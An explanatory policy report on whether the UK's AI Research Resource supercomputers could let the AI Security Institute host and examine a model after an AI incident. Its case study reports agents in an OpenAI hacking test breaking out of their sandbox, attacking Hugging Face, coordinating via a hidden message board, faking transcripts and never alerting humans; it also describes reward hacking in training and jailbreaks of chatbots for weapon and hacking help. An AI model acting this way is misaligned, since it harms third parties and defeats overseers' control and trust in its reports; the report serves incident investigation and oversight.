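# UK AI Research Resource supercomputers as a crisis reserve for government AI analysis

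## The machines, the institute and the idea of an emergency role

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the United Kingdom's public pool of AI supercomputers. Universities, companies and public bodies can apply to use the machines for free. The government has also said that it will use the pool to respond quickly to crises. If investigators suspected that an AI model had caused, or been used to cause, a serious incident such as a break-in at a hospital's computer network, could the government host or examine the model on its own supercomputers? The answer depends on the AI Security Institute (AISI) as well as the hardware, because the institute, which is the government body that tests advanced AI models, would probably do much of the work.

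### Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith

Isambard-AI is the best-documented machine in the pool and the UK's most powerful public supercomputer. The University of Bristol runs it at the National Composites Centre, just outside the city. It contains 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips. Each superchip joins one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of processor that does most of the arithmetic in AI, to one Arm-based central processor, and counts as one GPU. Four superchips make a node, a single computer within the supercomputer, and Isambard-AI has 1,362 nodes, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Fast links between the nodes let one large job run across many of them, though a small job may need only one.

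Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Isambard-AI in modules, and from outside it looks like four large shipping containers joined together. The government put £225 million into it. It opened officially on 17 July 2025 and took its first regular users that August. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* (2025) gives its contracted life as five years, possibly extended to six or seven, so any emergency role for it would end between 2030 and 2032.

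In November 2025 Isambard-AI ranked 11th in the TOP500, the international league table of supercomputers. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that it had fallen to 15th a year later. The table is a poor guide to how well a machine would run an AI model, because it ranks machines by Linpack, a test that solves large sets of equations using high-precision numbers, and AI models can work with much less precise ones. Isambard-AI reaches 216 petaflops on Linpack (a petaflop is a thousand million million calculations a second), but it is rated at 21 exaflops, roughly a hundred times higher, for the less precise arithmetic that AI models can use.

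Cambridge's contribution is harder to describe because sources differ on how Dawn relates to its successor, Zenith. Dawn, which the University of Cambridge built with Intel and Dell, has 1,024 Intel GPUs and dates from the start of the programme in 2023. In January 2026 the government allocated £36 million for a sixfold expansion using AMD chips, which ITPro's *Dawn, one of the UK’s most powerful supercomputers* covered as a boost to Dawn. The result opened in June 2026 as Zenith, and National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* called it the upgraded version of Dawn. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, last updated on 4 June 2026, lists Isambard-AI and Dawn. The UK government's *AI Research Resource*, as it stood in November 2026, offers access through Isambard-AI and Zenith, not Dawn.

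Cambridge's documents suggest that Zenith and Dawn are running side by side. The University of Cambridge's *UK Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* lists both as part of the AIRR. The university's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* describes separate login computers and a separate job queue for Zenith, and still includes instructions for people with Dawn accounts. Dawn was also still 117th in the TOP500 in November 2026, although a machine can stay on that list without a fresh test. Most likely, all three machines still run and new AIRR users go to Isambard-AI or Zenith, so an emergency plan written now should not count on Dawn.

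It is also unclear how much Zenith would add. BeBeez (2026) noted that its precise specifications had not been disclosed at the launch. Cambridge has since said that a node has eight AMD MI355X GPUs and two central processors, but its guide does not give the number of nodes. The service did not enter what Cambridge calls early access until August 2026.

### What the government bought the machines for

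In March 2023 the independent Future of Compute Review recommended a public pool of AI computing, and that spring's Budget allocated £100 million to it. On 1 November, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, raised the sum to £300 million. *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, from the public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), describes the plan at the time, which was to deliver Dawn by the end of the year and Isambard-AI in summer 2024, and to connect them through a shared software layer. The full Isambard-AI system arrived about a year late, though this was still fast for a supercomputer of its size.

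Ministers justified the funding partly as a way to examine advanced AI. In *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, they promised that researchers would use the two machines to "analyse advanced AI models to test safety features". They gave priority access to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that became AISI. An emergency role would therefore be closer to the original purpose than the present publicity suggests. By June 2026 the UK government was presenting the AIRR mainly as a way to ease a shortage of computing among researchers and small firms and to help economic growth. Start-ups backed by Sovereign AI, a state venture fund, now also get dedicated access to Isambard-AI.

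After the 2024 general election, the new government scrapped £1.3 billion intended for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and a larger AIRR. But in January 2025 it promised to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and it has since committed £1 billion to the expansion. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, told ITPro that Isambard-AI counts as existing capacity under the target. Twenty times the capacity of Isambard-AI alone would equal about 109,000 of its superchips.

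Commercial developers work on a larger scale than that. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips through a single agreement for a data centre in Tennessee, according to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026). Anthropic needs its chips to train new models and serve a very large number of customers at once. Investigators questioning one finished model should need far fewer, so the gap matters more for industrial policy than for an emergency.

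### How a user gets time on the machines

The AIRR awards time in GPU-hours, each equal to one GPU in use for one hour. A job that occupies a whole Isambard-AI node for a day uses 96 GPU-hours. UKRI runs most of the application routes. Gateway, meant for newcomers, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and Rapid Access offers small companies up to 20,000. Innovator, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered up to 150,000. Isambard-AI can supply about 131,000 GPU-hours a day, so a full Gateway award would run one node for about three and a half months, or the entire machine for less than two hours.

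An award gives a project an allowance of GPU-hours but does not reserve particular computers. To use it, the user logs in and submits a job, stating how many GPUs it needs and for how long. A program called the scheduler queues the job, assigns nodes to it once enough are free, and deducts the GPU-hours from the project's allowance. Zenith uses a common scheduler named Slurm. An urgent job can wait in the queue, or the operators can make room for it by stopping or suspending running jobs, called preemption.

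### What it takes to host a model

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training until the model produces useful output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Running a trained model is called inference, and it takes far less computing than training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, record its internal activity, and alter it by further training.

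Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. AISI could copy one of these open-weight models to Isambard-AI much as any other AIRR user might. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, and outsiders normally use these models through an API, sending requests to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs and receiving the replies.

The supercomputers are of limited use for a closed model until someone supplies the weights. With API access alone, the model runs elsewhere, and a machine in Bristol can do little beyond generating test questions and sorting through the answers. API access is also easy to lose. Olson recalls that in June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The main reason to host a model is that a copy of the weights already running on a British machine would not stop working in the same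 way.

### The AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. It became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government told Parliament that the new name better fitted what the team had always done. It said AISI works on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leaves bias and freedom of speech to others. Several of the incidents that might lead the government to focus on a particular model involve these risks.

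In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams, and £66 million a year. That is large for a government body of this type. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May.

The same report describes two of the institute's tests. In one, a chatbot had refused to help make anthrax, so four testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. In the other, the team took about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to close the gap. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for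 safety testing. Anthropic had withheld that model from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. AISI's findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Those results show that the institute can work at roughly the speed an emergency would require, but they came from tests in which the developer wanted to take part. AISI has no regulatory power and relies on voluntary agreements for access to developers' models. Its researchers also get no information on how the companies train their leading models. A company facing lawsuits over an incident might cooperate more slowly than one preparing a launch, and AISI could not compel it to act faster.

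The institute and the machines no longer belong to the same department, either. Both were under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which set up the AIRR, until the government broke DSIT up in July 2026. AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. DSIT's other duties were split between the Cabinet Office and two other departments, as the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* explains. The AIRR seems to have gone to one of those two, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The University of Cambridge credits the AIRR to BIST in its Zenith guide, and BIST published the first official evaluation of the AIRR in November. A request from AISI for emergency use of Isambard-AI would now go from one department to another.

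### Idle reserves and working reserves

A crisis reserve is computing capacity that the government can take over at short notice. The government could buy machines and keep them idle until an emergency. Investigators could then start as soon as they had the model, on hardware that no outside user had touched. The state would pay the full cost whether or not an emergency came, and because a supercomputer has a working life of five to seven years, it could reach the end of that life unused. Alternatively, ordinary users could fill the machines and be interrupted when something urgent happens. This costs almost nothing extra in quiet times, but in an emergency someone has to decide whose work to stop before the investigators can start.

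The AIRR is a reserve already in use. Olson reports that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity, with a little held back to keep queues from growing too long. If that figure is the share of superchips busy at a typical moment, fewer than 545 of the 5,448 are free, and the scheduler will normally be about to assign those to other users. This spare capacity is unlikely to grow. According to Salmon, the consultancy London Economics found in its evaluation for BIST that capacity had met demand in the AIRR's first period of operation, but it already saw signs of strain as further allocations began, especially those for Sovereign AI.

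Interrupting these users would do some harm, because many of them would have nowhere else to run their computing jobs. The evaluation counted 414 projects from 43 universities, and in a May 2026 survey, 87 per cent of Isambard-AI's users were doing work they could not have done without free access.

The government could also take a middle course, reserving part of a busy machine for one urgent purpose and interrupting other users only if that part proves too small. AISI's guaranteed share of AIRR time comes close to this. That share might be enough for a small investigation, without displacing anyone. How small an investigation could be depends on what the investigators have to find out.

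## What investigators of an AI incident need to do

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Investigators would want to know what the agent did, why, whether it would do the same again and how to stop it. They could answer some of these questions from records alone, but they would have to use the model to answer others, and they would need its weights for a few.

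### Five kinds of analysis

Reading logs and transcripts requires the least access. The hospital's logs list the logins, commands and file transfers on its own machines. The agent's operator, meaning whoever set it running, may also hold a transcript of the instructions the agent received, each action it took and the result. With many models the transcript includes a chain of thought, the text that the model writes while working towards its next action. These records can establish what happened, in what order, and often the apparent reason. The chain of thought is evidence of the reason but not proof, because a model can write reasoning that does not match what drove its behaviour. Investigators do not need the model's weights for this work, and they need serious computing only when there is too much for people to read and they use other models to read it.

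Re-running the episode through an API can show how likely the behaviour was and what set it off. A model's output varies between runs, so a single transcript cannot show whether the break-in would happen in one run in ten or one in ten thousand. Investigators rebuild the situation with the same instructions and tools, then run the model many times, changing one detail at a time. The weights stay with the developer, but the developer has to keep the right version of the model running, with its safeguards set as they were in the incident, and it can see everything the investigators ask.

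The third kind is behavioural testing on a privately hosted copy, which does need the weights. It is mainly used to find out what else the model would do, especially in situations worse than the one that occurred. For example, investigators could test whether an agent that copied patient records would also have shut down the hospital's systems. They could run many such tests through an API, but if they host their own copy, the developer cannot watch the tests, filter the replies or withdraw the model halfway through. The hospital's confidential data also stays on the investigators' machines. However, investigators then have to contain the model themselves, which is a real burden. Agents acted without permission during AISI's own cyber testing in July 2026.

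Inspecting the model's internal activity means recording the numbers it computes between taking in text and producing a reply. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, such as ones that accompany deception or appear when the input looks like a test. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and check the chain of thought against what they find. An ordinary API does not return these numbers, so investigators need either the weights or a developer willing to record the numbers for them. The methods are still immature, and a pattern that accompanies deception in one set of tests may mean something else in another.

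Finally, investigators can train the model further. They might train a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, which would show how much harm someone with the weights could do. They might instead train it against the behaviour that caused the incident, then test whether the behaviour has gone or has only become rarer. Some developers let customers do limited training through an API, but the developer decides what to allow, so in practice investigators need the weights for this work.

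Investigators need the developer's training records to work out how the model came to behave as it did. The weights alone are not enough, because they are the end product of training and contain no history of it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

One of the fullest public accounts of an AI incident concerns an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to see what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

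Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, the store from which they fetched software packages, and reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories (OpenAI, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

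Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but police who took up the case that week would have had no model to examine.

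OpenAI linked its model to the incident on 20 July, after its monitoring had raised an alert about something else. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same account in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the link the next day. Hugging Face had learned in detail what happened from its own logs, but OpenAI's records were needed to identify whose model was responsible.

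### What the outside investigators could see

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models. METR sent two of its staff and brought in a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions that the parties agreed in advance. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between agents, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed.

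The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for what they wanted.

The later visits mattered a great deal. At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR sampled messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and then provided a much fuller one. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action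 that produced them and believed it had found the agents behind six more. METR learned only on this third visit that some agents had managed to fake parts of their own transcripts, which it would have missed if the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the attacking agents were running the research model, and the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway. METR found at least 96 transcripts with faked records of commands, though all the fakes it spotted were small trials. A few agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

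METR's account of the motive differs from the others. In July Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to the test, and in August OpenAI still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. Their reasoning showed that they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by the wrong route, so they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. (OpenAI was not running any such check.) METR's account seems more convincing because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. It also matters for prevention, since securing the answers better would not have removed this motive.

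### What they could not check

METR could not use the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had locked down the research model's weights by 23 July and stopped running it on 25 July, four days before its agreement with METR. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use the model either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it limited METR to the first kind of analysis for that model. The methods METR describes all consist of reading, sorting and tracing records.

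The agreement also excluded three questions about the models' behaviour: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training and could be corrected. A private copy of the research model would have helped investigators study whether the agents would have done something worse and how to correct the behaviour. To find out whether there was a broader pattern and how the behaviour had arisen, investigators would need OpenAI's records of training and of other tests.

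OpenAI did some of this work itself. It reviewed millions of past runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that produced the research model. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It reported that the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in ChatGPT. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of METR's job.

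METR also did not assess how OpenAI had handled the warning signs, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identified as a main finding of the company's report. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and decided to let the test continue. To find out why, investigators would need to interview those staff and read their messages, and a supercomputer would not help with that.

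OpenAI also had some control over what METR could publish. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so. But METR admitted that, while drafting and editing, it had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. A government body that relies on voluntary access would face the same pressure.

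### Whether they needed their own computers

METR did not need its own computing. It worked at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free API credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the records. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. If they averaged five million tokens, the full set came to 6.5 billion. METR went through it twelve times, looking for a different behaviour each time. Twelve readings would have taken about 32 hours at OpenAI's initial limit of 40 million tokens a minute, and a little over three hours at the 400 million a minute it allowed on the final visit.

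By then there were too few people to read the results, and more GPUs would have produced more unread results. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and METR did not have time to study much of what several of the searches found.

The weakness of this arrangement was that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack METR was relying on it to describe. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic. METR noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out. OpenAI also had to turn off the filters that block requests about hacking before METR could use the model properly. METR could have compared the results with those of an unrelated model, and running that model on independent hardware would also have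 freed METR from OpenAI's speed limits and filters.

Hugging Face ran into similar filters, and nobody turned them off. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), leading commercial models refused to process its logs because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

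A hospital is unlikely to have the hardware or staff to do the same. The most immediate use for the AIRR after an incident might therefore be to run a model to analyse the evidence, before anyone has obtained the model under suspicion. AISI could prepare for this with an open-weight model of its choice, without needing permission from any AI company.

### When the developer does not help

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI came forward voluntarily, handed over its records and paid for the computing. Investigators with this much help can read the records without their own supercomputer. The case provides little evidence about whether they would need one for the other four kinds of analysis, which METR could not carry out on the main model, or for incidents in which they lack this help.

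Investigators would be in a different position if the developer refused to cooperate, if the model were open-weight and run by someone nobody could identify, or if someone had stolen the weights of a closed model.

| Type of incident | Records available | Use through the developer's API | Weights available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative developer | The victim's logs and the developer's transcripts | Yes, if the model is still running | Only if the developer agrees |
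| Uncooperative developer | The victim's logs | Public models only, as an ordinary customer | No |
| Open-weight model, operator unknown | The victim's logs | Not needed | Yes, once investigators identify the model |
| Stolen copy of a closed model | The victim's logs, plus anything on a seized machine | Probably, for the original model | From a seized machine or from the developer |

Investigators would most need independence if a developer refused to cooperate, but they would also have the least to work with. If OpenAI had refused to help, outsiders could have sent questions to the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards on, but would have learned little about the research model. Isambard-AI could have helped them read Hugging Face's logs, but Hugging Face had already done that on its own. The UK would probably start from this position if a developer kept quiet. *Artificial Intelligence*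 (2026), a written answer to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, addresses how AISI receives systematic information on AI incidents in critical national infrastructure. It cites AISI's collaboration with developers and mentions no duty to report.

A public supercomputer would be most useful if the attack was carried out by an open-weight model. Once investigators knew which model it was, they could download it and begin the last three kinds of analysis without asking anyone. Identifying it could be hard, though, because no developer could do what OpenAI did and find a match in its own records. Investigators could run several candidates in a copy of the victim's network and see which behaved most like the attacker, but this would be weak evidence because similar models may behave alike. They would also lack the operator's instructions, and if the operator had trained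 the model further, the public version would differ from the one used in the attack.

If someone stole a closed model, the developer would also be a victim and have good reason to help. It could run most of the tests on its own copy. Investigators would need to host a copy themselves if they had reason to distrust the developer's results, or if they had seized the thief's copy and wanted to know how it differed from the original, for instance whether the thief had trained away its refusals to help with attacks. The developer might well object to having another copy of its weights on a university's computer just after losing control of one.

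It isn't obvious that investigators would need the machines within hours in any of these cases. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI had begun shutting down the tests by 20 July, more than a week before METR arrived. METR published its findings four weeks after reaching its agreement with OpenAI. In an incident like that one, a delay of a day or two in clearing space on Isambard-AI would have made little difference. A delay would matter more if an open-weight agent were still attacking hospitals and defenders wanted to test countermeasures on a copy of it first.

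## Who can redirect the machines, and what AISI already has

To test countermeasures during an attack, AISI would need nodes on Isambard-AI the same day, when other people's jobs would be running on nearly all of them. The government does not appear to have published a procedure for taking over those nodes. It has kept a right to pause other users, and it has given AISI a share of the machines, which AISI allocates itself. Using that share would probably be quicker than pausing other users, but the size of the share does not seem to be public.

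### Who decides what runs on the machines

A government department sets the policy on who may use the AIRR and for what. UKRI runs most of the application routes and chooses projects together with the department. The universities of Bristol and Cambridge run the computers, so their staff would have to carry out any order to free nodes.

DSIT's powers are clearest in its *AIRR Heterogeneous Supercomputer Host Site Selection* (2026), an invitation to organisations that could host a £750 million addition to the AIRR, due to start work in early 2028. The host will run the site and keep the service secure, while DSIT "will retain responsibility for the access policy". The invitation does not cover Isambard-AI and Zenith, but they probably work in much the same way because they belong to the same programme. The listed criteria for choosing a host include power, space, cost and security, but not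 readiness to hand over capacity in an emergency. DSIT could still add that before signing an agreement.

DSIT last updated the invitation on 29 July 2026, a week after the Cabinet Office announced the department's break-up without mentioning the AIRR. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the page for the Gateway route, is the clearest sign that BIST now holds the AIRR, because it gives UKRI or BIST the final decision on each award.

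AISI and the AIRR now belong to different departments, but they share a minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds his post in both the Cabinet Office and BIST and attends cabinet, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. He could support AISI's request in one department and press for it in the other, although Jonathan Reynolds, who leads BIST, would presumably make the final decision there.

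If they disagreed, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, could settle it. On 30 November he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). An AI Taskforce also reports to him. Narayan's October 2026 statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, named Lord Vallance as the taskforce's chair. As science minister, Vallance presented the government's computing plans to the House of Lords in July 2025, so he should know the machines well.

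Some of the people who would handle such a request have changed. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. She gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair. The government had yet to name a new adviser when it announced the move (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Raconteur reports that AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, has warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random. With no published procedure, much would depend on whether officials in the two departments already knew whom to call.

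### The right to pause other users

The clearest emergency power over the AIRR is in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call for larger projects, as it stood in June 2026. UKRI and DSIT warn applicants that they "reserve the right to pause your access to AIRR" to make way for high-priority projects and urgent national requirements. They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling the work.

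A high-priority project is reason enough to redirect the machines, so the government would not have to declare an emergency. AISI could therefore ask for nodes to study a serious incident that was already over, as the one at Hugging Face was by the time METR arrived.

The warning names UKRI and DSIT together but leaves it unclear whether both must agree or either could act alone. DSIT's part in the decision has presumably passed to BIST.

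The warning may not cover everyone on the machines, either. UKRI's Gateway page has no similar warning, though the UKRI terms and conditions that Gateway users accept when they log in may include one. Start-ups backed by Sovereign AI get their time from a separate allocation. Unless their agreements contain the same condition, the government would have to ask them to give up their time or take all the nodes it needs from other users.

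A warning to users also does not oblige the University of Bristol to do anything. That would depend on the university's own agreements with the government. Bristol would be very unlikely to refuse, given who paid for the machine, but it might be slow. If an order came on a Saturday night, the staff on duty would need to know who was entitled to give it and how to check that it was genuine. (A fake emergency would be a good way to disrupt the UK's most powerful public supercomputer.)

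As a last resort, ministers can use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, including regulations to requisition property. They would probably not need it for a machine that the state paid for.

### What the crisis principle commits anyone to

The *UK Compute Roadmap*, which DSIT published in July 2025, sets out the government's promise to use the AIRR in a crisis. The promise is one of five principles for allocating time on the machines. The others are to back national priorities, favour large and ambitious projects, decide quickly, and concentrate time on the strongest applications.

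The fifth principle, "Acting fast in times of crisis", describes the AIRR as a national resource that will be used "to respond quickly to urgent or emerging needs", such as public health threats and "security scenarios". An AI agent loose in a hospital's network would easily qualify, but the principle doesn't set out what should happen next. UKRI's warning to applicants adds a little detail.

| | Crisis principle | UKRI's warning to applicants |
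|---|---|---|
| What justifies a diversion | Urgent or emerging needs, such as public health threats and security scenarios | High-priority projects and urgent national requirements |
| Who decides | Not specified | UKRI and DSIT |
| How long it can last | Not specified | Not specified |
| What displaced users receive | Not specified | As much notice as possible and help with rescheduling |

Some vagueness is useful because ministers cannot foresee every emergency. A tight definition written in July 2025 might have left out an attack by AI agents that nobody had told to attack anything. But someone still has to decide what counts as an emergency. It was easier to leave that open in 2025, when DSIT held both AISI and the AIRR and its secretary of state could have decided alone. Two departments would now have to agree, possibly during the incident.

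The lack of a time limit matters because a pause could take up much of the period in which users must use their GPU-hours, which is three months for a Gateway project. UKRI considers extensions only in exceptional circumstances, though an emergency pause ought to count as one. Users do not pay for their time on the AIRR, so there would be no fee to refund. Giving a company extra GPU-hours to make up for the interruption might be more complicated, because UKRI has to keep its awards within subsidy law. It already repeats its subsidy check before topping up a Gateway award.

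The Roadmap is a policy paper, not a law, so ministers could drop the principle without a vote in Parliament. Burnham's government, which took office in July 2026, does not appear to have repeated or withdrawn the principle. The government's website now labels the Roadmap as published under the previous Labour government, led by Keir Starmer. Even in 2025, ministers gave the principle little prominence. Their statement to MPs, in UK Parliament's *Publication of the UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), mentions dedicated access for AISI but not using the machines in a crisis.

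An official who needed nodes tomorrow would therefore do better to rely on UKRI's warning, because it names the bodies that can order a pause and the researchers who would lose computing time have had a chance to read it.

### Why investigators could not simply apply for time

The UK government divides ordinary use of the AIRR into two tracks. One is for general use, mostly short projects by universities, companies and public bodies. The other is for scientific research that supports national goals, with longer awards made through themed calls. An investigator without access to AISI's share could apply under either track, but neither would be suitable.

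| Route | Largest award, in GPU-hours | Time in which all of Isambard-AI would use it up | Main obstacle in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 1 hour 50 minutes | About a month from application to access |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 hours 40 minutes | Meant for small companies |
| Innovator | 150,000 | 27 hours 30 minutes | Closed in January 2026 |
| AI Open Access | 1,400,000 | Nearly 11 days | Other applicants review each application |

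The main problems with the awards are how long they take to get and how UKRI chooses the winners. Their size is less of a problem, because even a Gateway award would run 13 nodes for eight days, which might be enough for a small investigation.

Gateway has the lightest review. A member of the delivery team checks each application, asking whether the project uses AI in a novel way, who will benefit from its results and how it supports the government's industrial strategy or other priorities. UKRI aims to hand out time in fortnightly batches. If there aren't enough GPU-hours for all the good applications, UKRI decides partly by lottery and gives priority to people who have not used the AIRR before, so AISI could lose out to a newcomer.

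The AI Open Access call, which carries the warning about pauses, offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI over six or 12 months. It also covers work on AI for scientific discovery that Innovator used to support. Its other priority areas, which do not include AI security, are engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology.

The review would be a worse obstacle than the list of subjects. UKRI sends each applicant up to five other applications to assess, and rejects anyone who doesn't return the reviews on time. Investigators would have to describe a live security incident to rival applicants for the same machine, then interrupt their work to review proposals on unrelated subjects such as fusion or new materials. After that, UKRI may again use a lottery to choose between applications of similar quality.

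These rules are reasonable for research, where a month's wait is usually tolerable and random selection can be fairer than ranking applications by differences in merit too small to judge reliably. They were not written for emergencies, when government investigators would need either AISI's share or an order from UKRI and the department.

### The share that AISI allocates itself

In 2023, ministers promised AISI's predecessor priority access before they had a working machine to offer. The UK government's Roadmap turned that promise into a dedicated track for AISI, alongside another for Sovereign AI, to give both bodies reliable long-term capacity.

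AISI decides how to use its own track, without submitting each project to UKRI or waiting for reviewers. If its managers decided to stop one of their research projects and give its GPU-hours to an investigation, they could do so that day without asking BIST.

The government listed evaluating AI models, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and analysing risks from the most advanced systems as uses for the track. Examining a model implicated in an incident would clearly fit this list, so AISI would not need to invoke the crisis principle or argue about whether the incident was serious enough. The examination would mostly displace AISI's own work.

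The Roadmap guarantees AISI access but does not specify its share in nodes or GPU-hours. Five per cent of Isambard-AI would be about 272 superchips, or 68 nodes, and 1 per cent would be 13 nodes. These percentages are only illustrations, and the true share could be well outside this range. For comparison, the largest AI Open Access award, spread evenly over a year, would keep about 160 superchips busy.

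The form of AISI's share could matter more than its size, at least on the first day of a crisis. If the government gave AISI a yearly allowance of GPU-hours, AISI's jobs would join the queue on a machine that is normally more than 90 per cent full, unless Bristol had agreed to move them to the front. If Bristol instead keeps particular nodes for AISI, AISI could start as soon as it had stopped its own jobs. The word "dedicated" suggests reserved nodes, but the Roadmap uses "track" for its ways of awarding time, which suggests an allowance.

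AISI could remove much of this uncertainty by agreeing a rule with Bristol in advance. The rule would let a few named people at AISI move a job to the front of the queue, provided it used no more than a fixed number of nodes. Nobody would have to keep nodes idle, and ordinary users would lose only as many places in the queue as the emergency required.

If AISI's share proved too small, Sovereign AI's would be an obvious next source. Sovereign AI can also allocate its time without going through UKRI, and Raconteur reports that BIST and the Cabinet Office now divide responsibility for it. But the start-ups using that time would be harder to displace than AISI's own researchers. They may have investors and product launches that depend on the results, and the government backed them partly by promising them computing.

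### How much AISI has used the machines

There is much more evidence that AISI has this access than of what it has done with it. DSIT published the Roadmap in the month Isambard-AI opened, so the uses it lists for AISI's track could only be plans.

AISI's best-known tests would not normally have needed a British supercomputer. It tested Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, and in October Narayan told Parliament that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both are closed models, which outside testers usually reach through an API, so the tests do not show that AISI could run a very large model on Isambard-AI.

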